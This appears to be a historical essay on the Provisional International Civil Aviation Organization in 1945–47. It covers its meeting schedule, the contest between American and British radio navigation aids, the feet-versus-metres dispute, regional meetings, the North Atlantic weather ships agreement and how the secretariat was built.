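The short gaps between Council sessions mattered more. The longest lasted 67 days, in the summer of 1946, so a finished report never had to wait more than about ten weeks for the Council to convene. ICAN, by contrast, had held 29 sessions between 1922 and 1946, fewer than two a year even excluding the war years. Work in Montreal also continued between sessions. After the first session closed on 30 August 1945, the technical committees started on their subjects without waiting for the Council to return in October, according to *The CAA, PICAO, and the Establishment of International Aviation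 Standards*, a short history by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

### The states that could not keep up

The pace of these meetings led the Interim Assembly to ask, in Resolution XXIV, for drafts to circulate ninety days before a division met. PICAO had scheduled the first meetings close together because it needed early recommendations, and following this rule in 1945 would have slowed the work considerably. The RAC Division had already finished its first session by 13 November, ninety days after the Interim Council first met. The delay might have been worthwhile for some subjects. States had seen the Chicago drafts months earlier but not other governments' proposed changes, and an administration with few experts needed time to work out what those changes would mean at home.

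The resolution also asked for time to study final reports. Before it passed, states generally received the technical recommendations after the Council had approved them. PICAO did consult states first on customs, immigration and health checks. The Council sent out a draft on these on 2 March 1946 and asked for views within 60 days, but some governments missed the deadline and the Assembly had to give them until 15 June.

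Practice later moved toward what the Assembly wanted. By July 1947 the Air Navigation Committee was sending divisions' reports to governments for comment on the proposed standards before the Council considered them, as Shetty describes.

More notice could not solve the shortage of people. The Interim Assembly divided its detailed work among five commissions, but 31 of the 44 member states sent fewer than five delegates. Eleven states sent only one person each. New Zealand sent four delegates, while the United States sent 64, about a quarter of all the delegates from member states. The International Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, sent thirteen observers.

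New Zealand's team consisted of its High Commissioner in Canada, an air attaché and two people from the High Commissioner's office, and had nobody left to cover the legal commission. The attaché, Group Captain T. W. White, covered both air navigation and air transport, and turned down the vice-chairmanship of the air navigation commission because attending both kept him too busy.

These figures are for a general assembly, and attendance at the divisions may have been different. But small states probably found the divisions harder to take part in. One capable official could follow debates on both PICAO's budget and its headquarters, but could not be a specialist in radio, weather codes and airworthiness. The divisions also met often and far from Wellington. Small states could comment in writing or rely on larger states with similar interests, but they had fewer chances to change a text while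 the experts were still writing it.

Language was another obstacle. PICAO issued its technical material in English, French and Spanish. In Resolution XXII, the Assembly asked the Council to consider translations for technicians in other countries, who would have to use the procedures every day.

### Did states apply the Recommendations?

The evidence is thin. The main item is the New Zealand Delegation's claim of "widespread evidence", for which the delegates cited no national regulation.

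The timing is a reason to read this cautiously. The Interim Council approved the rules of the air on 25 February 1946, and the Assembly opened 85 days later. In that time a government would have had to receive the document, perhaps translate it, compare it with its own rules, and issue new regulations. Some governments could have done this with an order to their officials, but many had probably only begun.

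Some states also needed to change very little. New Zealand was still a party to the Paris Convention, and ICAN had regulated many of PICAO's subjects for years. A government that kept its old rule on right of way could truthfully say that it was applying the new recommendation, even though its pilots would have flown the same way without PICAO. Showing that PICAO made a difference would require an example of a national rule that changed after 1945 to match a PICAO document, and the delegation gave none.

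The delegates also had an incentive to be optimistic. They mentioned the evidence while arguing that PICAO did not need to make its recommendations legally binding, and that argument was stronger if states were already following the recommendations voluntarily.

An official New Zealand report of 1948, available through the national archive site Papers Past, gives a more cautious picture. It counts thirteen sets of technical standards with "many thousands of provisions", describes them as still far from settled, and calls it impracticable to examine how all of them applied in New Zealand. For drafts that ICAO had not yet adopted, it refers readers to Resolution II of the Chicago Conference, which had only urged states to move towards the drafts as fast as they could.

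Even a state that followed PICAO closely may have left little evidence that it did, because an official could copy a rule into national regulations without naming its source. On 13 April 1948, two days before it adopted Annex 2, ICAO's Council tried to make such copying easier to trace by asking states to use the exact language of ICAO's regulatory standards in their own rules where practicable, and to indicate where they departed from it.

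## How did PICAO choose between rival national systems?

PICAO usually revised a common draft, which worked where national rules were already similar. This method suited subjects less well when countries had invested in different equipment or grown used to different practices. For radio navigation, PICAO's experts watched the rival systems at work and recommended the American ones. For units of measurement, the Interim Assembly asked for a study instead of choosing between feet and metres. For airworthiness, PICAO issued recommendations by June 1946, but two years later the standards were still unsettled.

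### The competing radio systems

Engineers developed so many radio aids during the war that by 1946 airlines had more kinds than they could use. The engineer M. G. Scroggie noted in Wireless World (1946) that aircraft of BOAC, a British state airline, carried some 17 aerials. He warned that if development continued without coordination, an aircraft fitted for every country's ground stations would have little room for anything but radio gear.

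A pilot could use a ground station only with the matching equipment on board, and only if the station was working. Earl Howe gave an example in a House of Lords debate on 1 April 1947 (Hansard, 1947). In bad weather, an aircraft from Brussels could not land at Northolt, near London, and controllers sent it to Croydon, where the landing beam was out of order. It went back to Northolt, where the beam had also failed, and then to Manston, where the weather was too bad. It returned to Brussels and landed using a different radio aid, which it could use because it had apparently received its equipment in the United States.

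PICAO was already studying standard radio aids in November 1945, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1945). The Interim Council later created the Special Radio Technical Division to study them. The Interim Assembly endorsed its creation in Resolution XXVI, which mentioned only one of the division's tasks, coordinating research among member states. Within six months the division was recommending particular systems for worldwide use.

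PICAO chose three American systems. The instrument landing system (ILS) guides a pilot towards a runway the pilot cannot yet see. One radio beam, the localizer, marks the line of the runway, and another, the glide path, marks the slope down to it. Two pointers on a dial show whether the aircraft is left or right of the line and above or below the slope. Marker beacons on the ground show how far the aircraft has come. *Development of the civil aeronautics authority instrument landing system at Indianapolis* (1940) describes an installation with all these parts, so the Americans had several years' head start. ILS did not make fully blind landings routine, and pilots still wanted to see the ground before touching down.

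The omnidirectional range, or omnirange, is a beacon that gives a pilot a bearing from any direction. In the version Wireless World described, the beacon sends two signals that repeat 60 times a second. One is the same in every direction. The other comes from a rotating aerial, so its timing depends on the receiver's direction from the beacon. The receiver measures the gap between the two signals as a fraction of a cycle and shows it in degrees. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, the bearing is 90 degrees and the aircraft is due east of the beacon.

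Distance-measuring equipment (DME) on an aircraft sends a radio pulse to a beacon, times the reply, and converts the delay into a distance. The omnirange gives the aircraft's direction from the beacon, so the two together give its position.

Britain had alternatives to all three. The comparison below draws on Scroggie's survey and on the explanations that Lord Nathan, the Minister of Civil Aviation, gave in the Lords debate.

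| System | Country | What the pilot got | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For landing* | | | |
| ILS | United States | Direction and descent path on one dial | Needed special receivers on board |
| Ground Controlled Approach (GCA) | United States | Spoken instructions from a controller watching radar | Needed trained ground crews and a common language |
| Standard Beam Approach (SBA) | Britain | Direction, and signals over marker beacons | No descent path |
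| Beam Approach Beacon System (BABS) | Britain | Direction and distance | No guidance on height |
| *For finding the way* | | | |
| Omnirange with DME | United States | Bearing and distance from a beacon | Short range at low altitude |
| Gee | Britain | Position, worked out from a cathode-ray screen | Someone had to take the readings |
| Decca | Britain | Continuous readings for use with a special map | Readings became ambiguous after an interruption |

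### The demonstrations of 1946

Both countries were promoting their equipment before the division met. In March 1946 Britain showed seven Royal Air Force systems and Decca to representatives of 21 countries, according to the newspaper report *The World Sees Radar* (Papers Past). Decca's makers already had a large contract to install it in France and the French colonies.

Britain and the United States, the two main rivals, had similar amounts of time for their official demonstrations that autumn. *Report of the Cot Division* (1948) gives the dates as 9 to 26 September in Britain, 7 to 26 October in the United States and 28 to 29 October in Canada. The British government published a handbook for its demonstrations, with details of about fifty systems. At Indianapolis, from 10 to 23 October, the US Civil Aeronautics Administration showed its navigation and air traffic control equipment to representatives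 of 60 foreign countries, by the FAA's count, compared with the 54 states that had attended the Interim Assembly.

The division then met in Montreal, and on 23 November it recommended ILS and the omnirange with DME as world standards. Edward Warner, the President of the Interim Council, predicted that a uniform system would simplify crew training and save airlines and governments a good deal of money.

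No member state was legally required to install the American systems, because the duty in Article XIII covered only recommendations made by the Interim Council, and the Council never adopted the division's report. Britain also had reservations about a number of details. The outcome was unclear even to interested outsiders such as Lord Selkirk, who complained in the Lords debate that it was very difficult to find out what the people meeting in Montreal had in mind.

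### Did the American systems win on merit?

PICAO probably chose ILS mainly on merit. ILS showed the pilot both direction and descent path on one dial, while SBA and BABS left out the descent path. The British firm Pye was already making a modified version of ILS. Lord Nathan told the Lords that Britain would install ILS once enough equipment was available, and that two civil aerodromes already had the military version. In the meantime, Britain would extend SBA from eleven civil aerodromes to forty. Nathan stressed that British aircraft flew abroad and foreign ones came to Britain, so part of ILS's appeal was that other countries would have it too.

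The case for the omnirange and DME was weaker. They gave simple readings, which mattered because airlines no longer wanted wartime displays that took skill to interpret. But their very high frequency signals had a short range when an aircraft flew low. Decca worked at low altitudes, with a useful radius of about 300 miles at night and over 1,000 by day. Scroggie thought it had "much in its favour" if its makers could fix the ambiguous readings. Experts could reasonably have disagreed about which was better.

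American influence may therefore have mattered more here. The Civil Aeronautics Administration opened offices in Paris, London, Cairo, Mexico City and Sydney. It also sent technical missions to Turkey and six Latin American countries, in the FAA's words, to "help pave the way for the adoption of U.S.-developed navigation aids". Six of these seven countries had seats on the Interim Council, but the Council did not vote on the division's report. The FAA also does not date the missions, so some may have come after the decision.

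Price is a less convincing explanation, because Britain was rationing petrol to save dollars, and other countries short of dollars would also have found American equipment hard to pay for. The equipment airlines already had may have mattered more. American airlines had come out of the war far stronger than European ones, so a country that wanted foreign traffic could expect many of the first aircraft to arrive with American radios.

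Britain's later conduct suggests it accepted ILS but not the rest. It kept three chains of Gee stations in service, added a fourth in Scotland, and offered to help extend Gee in Europe. Earl Howe had heard that Britain and the United States also disagreed about the wavelength for DME. PICAO could not assign radio frequencies, even for systems that everyone wanted. Civil aviation had to compete with other users for them at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union.

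ICAO's first binding standards for radio aids took effect on 1 March 1950, according to ICAO's *Annex 10 Amendment No 43*, more than three years after the Montreal meeting. The contents page of the first edition of *Annex 10 Aeronautical Telecommunications* lists specifications for ILS, GCA and the omnirange, but not for DME.

Decca's supporters had not given up. In January 1959 the British government said it would instruct its delegates to an ICAO conference to "advocate strongly" the adoption of Decca (Hansard, 1959). On 8 April 1960 ICAO's Council chose the omnirange with DME by 14 votes to 7, exactly the two-thirds majority needed for an Annex. *Pictorial Presentation* (1961), an article in a British engineering journal, called it a "black day" for British aviation and blamed political expediency. The article openly favoured Decca, but the vote itself shows that a third of the Council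 was still unconvinced more than thirteen years after the division made its choice.

The American systems have lasted. The journalist Kieran Daly reported that a 1995 ICAO meeting kept ILS as an international standard "for the foreseeable future", although some European countries wanted to replace it at certain airports with a newer microwave system. The seventh edition of the Annex's first volume still has specifications for ILS, the omnirange and DME.

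### Feet or metres?

The dispute over units was older than PICAO. ICAN had adopted the metric system for air navigation, but several large aviation countries had stayed outside ICAN. As a compromise, Resolution IV of the Chicago Conference's Final Act called for both metric and English units in publications that directly affected air navigation, where the metric system seemed impracticable or undesirable as the main international standard. The conference left further unification to PICAO.

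By 1946 PICAO was adding to the confusion, because the units in its general recommendations did not fully match those from its regional meetings in Dublin and Paris. According to the New Zealand Delegation, most states used non-metric units in aviation, but the metric states "continually pressed" for everyone to adopt metric units. The metric states had a fair argument, since some had changed to the metric system long before and had followed the only existing international standard.

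In Resolution XXVII, the Interim Assembly agreed that a single system of measurement was desirable, above all for messages between aircraft and the ground. It noted that most pilots, controllers, aircraft instruments and in-flight maps used non-metric units. It said that immediately replacing the foot with the metre for vertical measurements in these conditions "presents an element of hazard".

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend to 1,000 metres (about 3,280 feet). If the pilot catches only the number and has an altimeter marked in feet, the aircraft will go about 2,280 feet too low and could hit a hillside. Even a pilot who notices the difference has to convert the figure while flying. Conversion also spoils the round numbers that the Chicago Conference had wanted crews to remember, since 1,000 feet becomes 305 metres.

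The hazard lay in the changeover, because crews with metric training, maps and instruments could fly safely in metres. The Assembly therefore did not rule out the metric system. It gave a special committee of the Council three tasks:

- to find out how serious the problems caused by mixed units were, and how best to overcome them;
- to recommend the quickest route to agreement on as many units as possible for messages between aircraft and the ground;
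- to study what steps a change to the metric system would require, and when they should happen, if states finally decided to make it.

The second task made the problem more manageable because states could keep their own units in workshops and design offices as long as pilots and controllers used the same ones on the radio. The first edition of Annex 5, which ICAO's Council adopted on 16 April 1948, followed this approach and covered only "Dimensional Units to be used in Air-Ground Communications".

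Agreement on height took much longer. According to ICAO's *Units of Measurement to be Used in Air and Ground Operations* (2010), the current form of Annex 5, the Council cut the unit tables from five to two in December 1951. Ten years later it made the two tables identical except for altitudes, elevations, heights and vertical speeds, the measurements that had worried the Assembly in 1946.

The standard system for international aviation is now the modern metric system, known as SI. The Annex still permits the foot for vertical distances, the nautical mile for long distances and the knot for speed, all for "temporary use" until the Council sets dates for ending it. The Council set such a date for the bar, a unit of pressure, in 1984, but the temporary permission for feet has lasted for decades. The Civil Aviation Authority of Malaysia's *Units of Measurement to be Used in Air and Ground Operations*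 (2026) shows that the regulator was still basing its national rules mainly on the 2010 edition of the Annex in July 2026.

### How safe should an aircraft have to be?

Airworthiness was one of the first subjects to divide PICAO's members. According to the FAA, some countries, which it does not name, wanted lower minimum requirements than those of the United States when the technical committees started work in the autumn of 1945.

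The United States could have kept stricter rules for its own aircraft whatever minimum PICAO recommended. But once the Chicago Convention was in force, Article 33 would require countries to recognize foreign certificates issued under rules that met ICAO's minimum standards. A low minimum would oblige the United States to keep admitting aircraft that fell short of its own rules, while a high one would let it refuse them. Countries with less demanding rules had reason to want a low minimum, because a high one could shut their aircraft out of foreign airspace or force them to pay for modifications.

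The airworthiness experts agreed on a text. The New Zealand Delegation reports that PICAO had sent member states recommendations on airworthiness, among other subjects, by the time of the Interim Assembly. Neither the delegation nor the FAA records whether the minimum was close to the American level or below it.

PICAO's recommendations did not affect whether countries recognized each other's certificates, so a country lost little by letting through a recommendation it disliked. PICAO left the harder task of agreeing on standards that did affect recognition to its successor, ICAO. The 1948 New Zealand review, on Papers Past, still listed airworthiness among the unsettled standards.

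### What made a dispute possible to settle

PICAO could settle a dispute most easily when states could adopt the common system without first giving up their own. An aerodrome could install ILS beside its old landing beam and run both until airlines had changed their receivers. Many civil aerodromes still needed equipment in 1946, so even a recommendation without legal force could influence what governments bought. Pilots and controllers could not use feet and metres side by side, because they needed a shared unit to keep aircraft safely separated by height. Changing units required a common date and new instruments, maps and training, none of which PICAO could order.

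Demonstrations also helped, but only with some questions. Experts could watch an ILS approach and judge whether it worked, but no demonstration could show how much extra safety would justify the cost of a stronger aircraft, or which countries should bear that cost.

PICAO's weak legal powers made it easier for members to reach decisions, but those decisions were not always final. Britain could let the radio recommendations pass with reservations because they did not oblige it to abandon Gee or Decca. PICAO's choice of ILS lasted because Britain wanted ILS too, but its choice of the omnirange with DME needed a formal vote by the permanent organization in 1960 to become final.

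## How did PICAO turn standards into air navigation services?

A standard for radio beacons or weather reports helps a pilot only if someone installs the beacon and observes the weather. PICAO had no equipment of its own, so it convened regional meetings where governments worked out which services each region needed and who should provide them. When no single state would pay for a service, such as weather ships in the middle of the Atlantic, PICAO brought the interested states together to share the cost.

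### The wartime services close

During the war the Allied forces built airfields, radio stations and weather stations along many long-distance routes. The US Army alone ran about 958 airfields and bases outside the continental United States, at a cost of about $1.9 billion, according to a McGill University thesis based on ICAO's papers (Pandya, 1961, *Joint Support Arrangements for Air Navigation Facilities in International Civil Aviation*). Civil aircraft also benefited from these facilities, but the armed forces had much less reason to keep them open in peacetime.

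Weather ships, which stay near a fixed point at sea and report conditions by radio, disappeared especially fast. By Pandya's count, there were 17 to 21 such stations in the North Atlantic in 1945, six in February 1946 and one in mid-May. Meanwhile, civil air traffic grew to about 10,000 crossings a year by 1948.

Article 28 of the Chicago Convention makes each state responsible for airports, radio and weather services in its own territory, as far as it finds practicable. That left nobody responsible for the open ocean. It also placed a heavy burden on countries such as Iceland, which lay on a major route and provided services almost entirely for foreign airlines.

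### Ten regions

In November 1945 the Interim Council divided the world into ten air navigation regions, which overlapped in places. Headquarters remained responsible for the worldwide rules, and the regions dealt with services, which depended on local conditions. According to ICAO's account of its foundation, the main difficulty over the North Atlantic was long-range navigation, while in Europe it was coordinating long flights with domestic and short international ones.

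Each region was to have its own meeting of experts from the states concerned. The airlines largely planned the routes, and the meeting then had to:

- decide which airports, weather reports and navigation aids the region needed;
- check how far the existing ones met that need;
- agree what to add, and which states should provide it;
- work out local procedures to supplement the worldwide standards.

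The Interim Council then considered the meeting's recommendations, but it had no more power to enforce them than it had to enforce its technical rules. Even under Article 69 of the Convention, a state that ignores the Council's recommendations about its facilities does not break the treaty.

PICAO first called these gatherings "route service conferences". In April 1946 the Council renamed them regional air navigation meetings, partly because nobody could find a French translation for "route service", according to ICAO's postal history. They drew a larger share of the states concerned than meetings in Montreal did.

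Four regions were urgent because they had military facilities that airlines could use but that would probably soon close. These were the North Atlantic, Europe and the Mediterranean, the Caribbean, and the Near and Middle East.

### The Dublin meeting

The North Atlantic meeting opened in Dublin on 4 March 1946. The delegates found a serious lack of weather observations and navigation facilities on the world's busiest ocean route, according to ICAO's *The North Atlantic Ocean Stations Agreement*. They recommended a network of ships to observe the weather, relay messages and carry out rescues. They also worked on standard operating procedures for North Atlantic flights and made recommendations on air traffic control, communications and weather services in Iceland. The Interim Council adopted the Icelandic recommendations on 17 April and 9 May.

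The meeting was technical, but governments also had commercial interests to protect. Three days before it opened, the Irish cabinet approved instructions for its delegates (*Extract from the minutes of a meeting of the Cabinet*, 1946, in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy). They were to make Shannon Airport the European centre for exchanging weather data with the United States and secure a large air traffic control area for it. They were also to encourage a search and rescue centre in Ireland without accepting financial responsibility for it, and to reject any suggestion that Ireland help pay for weather ships.

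The Irish cabinet agreed to expand the country's weather service and develop Shannon as fully as possible, and left the question of recovering the cost from other governments until later. A regional plan could thus draw on national ambition for facilities that brought the host country traffic or prestige, but not for ships hundreds of miles out at sea, which brought neither.

Other governments doubted that they could afford even the facilities on their own territory. The meeting wanted more weather stations in the far north, but the delegates of Norway, Iceland and Denmark warned that their governments might not be able to provide them without help.

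At the Interim Assembly that summer, Ireland's delegates heard many compliments on the Dublin arrangements, according to Documents on Irish Foreign Policy's *Extracts from the report of the Irish Delegation to the first assembly* (1946). In Resolution III, the Assembly called regional meetings "an essential function of PICAO", but said that states had not benefited fully from them because they had too little time to prepare and to study the results.

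### Paris, Washington and Cairo

The Paris meeting, for Europe and the Mediterranean, ran from 24 April to 15 May 1946 and ended six days before the Assembly opened. It also supported the plan for weather ships. Washington hosted the Caribbean meeting, and Cairo hosted the Middle East meeting. The New Zealand Delegation reported that only two regional meetings had taken place by the time of the Assembly, so the Washington and Cairo meetings came later. Australia was to host the South Pacific meeting in early 1947.

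Because a plan agreed at a single meeting could easily lapse once the experts left, the Assembly approved the principle of permanent regional offices in Resolution XV and left the details to the Council. The offices gave headquarters a regular link with governments on air navigation and were meant to help states solve problems specific to their region.

### Weather ships for the North Atlantic

Forecasters had wanted a permanent weather ship in the Atlantic since at least 1921, and France fitted one out in 1938. Without such ships, reports came only from merchant shipping lanes. *Ocean Weather Ships* (Johnson, 1948) described large blank areas between the lanes where a storm system could form unnoticed. Johnson directed Britain's Meteorological Office and had signed the weather ship agreement for the British government.

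Airlines also needed information that merchant ships could not supply, especially about the winds at 20,000 feet and higher. A crew that knew these winds could choose a faster route. Better forecasts let an aircraft carry less reserve fuel, which made each flight cheaper.

The Interim Council raised the matter with the North Atlantic states during the Assembly, and their delegates met on 3 and 5 June. Resolution XIX then ruled out paying for the ships from PICAO's General Fund, to which every member contributed. The states "interested in these facilities" would instead provide money, ships or staff in proportions they agreed among themselves.

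Thirteen states sent delegations to a conference in London on 17 September 1946, and they had a complete scheme within eight days. Britain proposed a separate committee to coordinate the ships, but the conference gave this task to PICAO. Nine governments signed the agreement on 25 September. The Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation des actes internationaux suivants* (1950), the Belgian bill to approve it, includes the full text. These were the main terms:

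- The signatories would have thirteen stations, lettered A to M, in operation by 1 July 1947.
- Each ship would report surface weather eight times a day and measure winds aloft at least four times a day. It would also measure temperature, humidity and pressure aloft at least twice a day.
- The ships would serve as radio beacons, help aircraft to navigate, and take part in rescues.
- The Council could change a station's position only if the government running it agreed.
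- If a state abandoned a station without every signatory's consent and the Council could not restore the service within 90 days, the whole agreement would end.

Under the last term, no state had to keep paying for a network that others had left, but one withdrawal could end the scheme.

Keeping one ship on station took at least two ships, so the plan needed 26, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Weather Ships* (1947). Britain expected to pay £160,000 a year and the United States about £600,000, according to Gardner's newspaper report *Maintenance By 13 Nations* (January 1947). The British figure is roughly £80,000 per station, or about $320,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The Evening Star's *Rescue Stations* (1946) had put the cost much higher, at $1,000,000 per station, which may have included buying or equipping the ships.

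Most states contributed by running stations. The United States took seven and shared an eighth with Canada, Britain took two, France took one, and Belgium and the Netherlands shared one. Norway ran station M, in the far north-east. Sweden covered 43 per cent of the cost, Britain 35 per cent and Norway 22 per cent. Britain could pay its share in kind and supplied the ships. Ireland, despite its cabinet's decision in March, promised £5,000 a year. Portugal joined in January 1947 with £1,000 a year.

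Gardner thought the division roughly followed use, since American airlines expected to run about two thirds of the flights. In 1948 nine governments divided the bill for air navigation services in Iceland that supported flights on the same ocean route. As a rough check on Gardner's view, the table compares the shares of that bill with the shares of the thirteen weather stations. The comparison assumes that every station cost the same and that Canada took up its option to run half of station B.

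| State | Weather stations, 1946 agreement | Users' payments to Iceland, 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| Britain | 18.1% | 11.1% |
| France | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| Canada | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Netherlands | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Belgium | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Sweden | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Norway | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Denmark | None | 1.9% |

The American share was close to what Gardner's explanation predicts, but Belgium's was about three times the predicted amount. The Belgian government complained that it was paying too much for the few Atlantic flights its airline made. Britain's larger share is easier to justify, because its weather mostly arrives from the Atlantic and the ships improved forecasts for everyone in the country, not just airlines.

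The agreement had no procedure for adjusting the shares as traffic changed, and it could not make every user pay. Pandya reports that the Council unsuccessfully asked Switzerland, which was trying out North Atlantic flights, to join.

### What happened to the ships

The signatories missed their deadline of 1 July 1947. Britain's first ship was not ready to sail until that August. By February 1948, Johnson counted twelve ships from six countries in operation, enough to keep about six stations continuously manned. Johnson nevertheless presented the ships as proof that international cooperation could be "both speedy and effective", which was true of the negotiations but hardly of the ships.

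The partial network was already useful. On 14 October 1947 the flying boat Bermuda Sky Queen, on its way from Ireland to Newfoundland, met strong headwinds and ran low on fuel. Its captain turned towards the American ship on station C and landed beside it in ten-metre seas. The ship's crew rescued everyone on the flying boat.

The agreement never took legal effect. Every signatory had to accept it, and Belgium needed its parliament's approval. The Belgian government did not introduce the bill until October 1950, after the agreement's planned end date of 30 June 1950. The other governments went ahead anyway, and according to Pandya the whole network was working by 10 June 1949. By then, governments had signed a replacement agreement that cut the number of stations to ten and based each state's share on its scheduled flights. Belgium gave up running a ship and paid £26,000 a year instead.

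PICAO's informal approach therefore worked better than strict treaty procedure would have, because governments could start sending ships before every parliament had voted, much as they had joined PICAO itself before ratifying the Convention. But the scheme depended on their continued consent. In 1953 the United States decided to withdraw because it was paying more than its airlines' share of the benefits, and a 1954 agreement reduced the network to nine stations.

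### Iceland and Greece ask for help

Chapter XV of the Convention allows a state to seek outside money for airports and other facilities that international flights need. PICAO used the chapter as a guide before the Convention took effect and interpreted it as also covering the high seas.

Iceland had a strong bargaining position. In October 1946 its government said it could no longer tolerate interference from a station at Vík that was part of Loran, a long-range radio navigation system, and asked for international money to replace the station with another type. Losing the signal in winter would have seriously disrupted Atlantic flying, so the Interim Council asked Iceland to keep the station open for the time being. Iceland agreed on condition that others paid the running costs. Five states whose airlines used Loran worked out the terms and concluded the arrangement in April 1947. In the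 wider agreement of 1948, Iceland agreed to pay 17.5 per cent of the later cost of its services, and the other users paid the rest.

Greece wanted help with an international airport near Athens. The Interim Council set up a special committee, gathered information from Greece and from states interested in flying there, and studied past and planned traffic through Athens and the other aerodromes in the area. It also asked whether the new International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, now part of the World Bank, might lend money for such projects.

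The Assembly approved of this careful approach in Resolution XX, but refused to pay for the airport from the General Fund. It told the Council to call a meeting of interested states to discuss how to finance, build and run the airport. In December 1946 Greece also said it could not afford to restore its damaged network of weather stations. The Council was not convinced that this qualified for joint support and did not grant the request.

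In 1949, a conference in London was still discussing air navigation services in Greece. By 1961, when Pandya was writing, ICAO's joint schemes covered Iceland, Greenland, the Faroe Islands and the weather ships, but not Greece.

### Who should pay for shared facilities?

Resolution XX turned the Greek case into a general rule. The General Fund could pay for investigations, negotiations and conferences, but not for buying, building, maintaining or operating anything. If users later agreed to finance a project, they had to repay any substantial preparatory costs. If the Council rejected the project, the General Fund paid those costs.

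This was stricter than the Convention required. Under Article 73, the Council may use general funds for current spending on such facilities, within limits set by the Assembly. Only capital costs must be charged to the states that consent to pay them.

The rule had advantages. New Zealand did not have to pay for ships in the Atlantic, and PICAO's budget could stay small. A dozen interested governments could reach agreement in eight days without persuading the rest of the membership. Contributions in kind also let them use ships and crews they already had. A poor state could ask for help without paying for a detailed study, since the General Fund covered the study even if the request failed.

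But PICAO could finance only projects that other states valued enough to pay for. Rich countries' airlines needed Iceland's radio signals every day, so Iceland could find partners. Greece had to show that enough foreign traffic would use Athens, but it might have needed a new airport to attract that traffic. Other governments had reason to object, because an airport serves its own country in ways that a mid-ocean weather ship does not. Still, the rule made no allowance for poverty, and a country with few foreign flights could remain without the facilities it needed to attract more.

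The Assembly asked the Council to explore two other sources of money: loans from the International Bank, and a common fund, paid for by all members, for airports and navigation facilities. The Bank was willing to lend on certain conditions, but only for construction, so a poor state would still have had to cover the running costs each year. The committee that studied the common fund decided it was not yet practicable, and suggested only a small emergency fund to prevent essential services from breaking down.

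## How was the PICAO secretariat built and paid for?

PICAO's General Fund mainly had to support staff, offices and meetings, since it did not pay for weather ships or airports. The secretariat began with 25 officials on loan from the Canadian government and had 190 staff by the end of 1946. PICAO spent about $1.9 million in the financial year 1946–47, but its work cost a good deal more, because Canada and other governments provided people, furniture and services that did not appear in its accounts.

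### The Canadian Preparatory Committee

When the Interim Agreement entered into force on 6 June 1945, PICAO had no staff, money or offices. The executive committee of the Chicago Conference had recommended a temporary seat in Canada, which was away from the fighting in Europe but had close ties to the continent. On 22 June the Canadian government set up the Canadian Preparatory Committee to prepare PICAO for the Interim Council's first session. According to ICAO's *1945*, the committee held 18 meetings in Montreal, Ottawa and Washington over the next seven weeks. Wing Commander P. A. Cumyn of the Canadian Cabinet Secretariat chaired the committee, and its 25 seconded staff worked from the Windsor Hotel in Montreal.

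The committee prepared the agenda for the first session, organization charts, lists of posts, recruitment rules, administrative and financial regulations, and a draft budget. Cumyn acted as temporary Secretary General when the Council opened on 15 August. Because the committee had prepared these papers, the Council could adopt a policy on staff appointments by 29 August.

Canada provided the committee's funds and personnel. In Resolution XXXV, the Interim Assembly thanked the Canadian government for bearing the committee's expenses "in substantial measure", which suggests that Canada paid most but perhaps not all of them.

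### Warner and Roper

At its third meeting, on 17 August, the Council unanimously elected Edward Warner of the United States as its President for two years. (ICAO's biography of Warner gives the date as 15 August, the day the session opened.) Warner was an engineer who had taught aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, run aerodynamic research for the US government and edited the magazine *Aviation*. He had also been Assistant Secretary of the Navy for Aeronautics and vice-chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. After reporting for the technical standards committee at Chicago, he spent much of the following months preparing for the new organization and helped the Canadian Preparatory Committee with its arrangements.

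The Council chose Albert Roper as Secretary General. Roper, a French lawyer and former fighter pilot, had led ICAN's secretariat since 1922, and he had done similar work before ICAN opened. Between 1920 and 1922, while states were still ratifying the Paris Convention, he used the title Provisional Secretary General and prepared for the opening at a series of international conferences, according to *Albert Roper*, an article on ICAO's news site, Uniting Aviation. The Canadian government invited him to help prepare for PICAO, and he reached Montreal in early July 1945.

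Warner knew what the experts at Chicago had agreed, and Roper knew how to keep technical rules up to date. Roper accepted the post on the understanding that he would stay with ICAN until ICAO superseded it. Holding both posts made it easier to coordinate the two bodies, and European governments that still relied on ICAN's rules already knew the head of PICAO's staff. But it also divided his time, since ICAN met in London in August 1945 and in Dublin in October 1946 while the Interim Council was sitting in Montreal.

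Both men stayed on at ICAO, Roper as Secretary General until the end of 1951 and Warner as President of the Council until April 1957.

### Staff and offices

The secretariat more than doubled in 1946. The figures below come from ICAO's postal history.

| Date | Staff | Offices in Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | 85 | Parts of six floors of the Dominion Square Building |
| June 1946 | 140 | Administrative staff start moving to the Sun Life Building |
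| End of 1946 | 190 | Both buildings |
| July 1947 (as ICAO) | 250 | Both buildings, with the President and Secretary General now in Sun Life |

By January 1946, PICAO already had three times as many staff as ICAN had in 1939. It worked on more subjects than ICAN and had begun to plan services region by region. It issued its technical material in three languages, and the Assembly still wanted faster translation.

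The staff worked under the Secretary General in specialist sections, such as one for meteorology. They organized meetings, redrafted the technical divisions' reports, and wrote to governments and visited them. In 1946 PICAO's Assembly approved regional offices and asked for a Public Information Group to seek worldwide publicity with as few people as possible and without duplicating the work of national publicity officials. The secretariat apparently had no separate legal department, since delegates to ICAO's first Assembly in May 1947 received a paper on whether to form one.

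PICAO worked in modest conditions, in rented offices with mostly borrowed furniture. The Canadian government lent furniture for the whole Secretariat except the President's and Secretary General's offices, the Council Chamber and one committee room, and ICAO did not replace it until 1949. PICAO sometimes used space belonging to the International Labour Organization (ILO), which had moved its head office from Geneva to Montreal during the war.

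### Hiring for an organization that might soon end

PICAO could exist for three years at most, so people who left secure posts to work there could not be sure of having a job in 1948. Nobody knew where the permanent organization would be based until the last days of the Interim Assembly. On 6 June 1946 the delegates chose Montreal with 27 votes, against 9 for Paris, 4 for Geneva and 1 for an unnamed city in China. They also directed the Secretariat to keep working under its existing rules when the Convention came into force, until ICAO replaced it or decided otherwise. This gave the staff some reassurance but did not promise them permanent work.

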